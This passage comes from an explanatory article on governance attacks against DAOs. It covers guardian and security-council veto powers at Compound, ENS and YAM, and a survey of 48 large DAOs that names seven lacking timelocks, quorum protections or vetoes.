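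Compound could have avoided these gaps by making the guardian's power permanent, but the guardian could then have canceled any proposal to take that power away. Token voting was supposed to remove the need to trust a few people in this way. Like delegates, the signatories may also own few tokens, in which case the token's price gives them little reason to behave well.

ENS, a DAO that runs a naming system for Ethereum addresses, tried to limit this risk. Its treasury was growing while holders delegated a smaller share of their tokens, so members feared that someone could buy control for less than the treasury was worth. In early 2024, the treasury was worth about 2.5 times as much as all delegated votes, but only a tenth as much excluding its own ENS tokens. An attacker might have gained much less than the treasury's total value, since the price of ENS would probably have fallen.

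The ENS DAO gave a security council a two-year power to cancel proposals. The council can't spend money or pass proposals, so a thief who stole its members' keys couldn't empty the treasury. ENS accepts that the thief could still block the DAO's decisions.

Guardians also have to decide what counts as an attack, and they may have an interest in the outcome. After YAM's holders voted to redeem their tokens, an investor called 1tx.capital tried to move treasury funds left unclaimed after a year to a wallet it had created. In a proposal on Yam's voting page, the guardians called this an attack on the treasury and accused the investor of misrepresenting them. They asked holders to approve a new redemption plan that would override any conflicting proposals, and the holders did.

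### How many large DAOs lack these defences?

Pahari and colleagues chose their 48 DAOs from those with the largest treasuries on Ethereum in May 2024. Besides missing timelocks, they found that the rules of 44 DAOs did not prevent last-minute votes from deciding the result, and that 15 DAOs had no trusted party who could stop a malicious proposal.

Seven DAOs had the same three weaknesses as Compound: anyone could buy votes, a late surge could decide the result, and nobody could veto it. They were Uniswap, Radicle, Gitcoin, Silo, Ampleforth, Hop and Cryptex.

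Some of these seven were more attractive targets than others. Feichtinger and colleagues compared each DAO's treasury, excluding its own token, with the value of all its delegated votes in early 2024. Ampleforth's treasury was worth about five times as much as its delegated votes, Gitcoin's about 41% as much and Radicle's about 26%. Uniswap's treasury held only its own token, so a thief would have lost money if the token's price fell. That is some protection, but BonkDAO's treasury was also in its own token.

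The sample probably makes DAOs look safer than they are. Pahari and colleagues left out any DAO that had not held a vote in the previous six months, which excludes abandoned projects like Synthetify, where an attacker is least likely to meet opposition.
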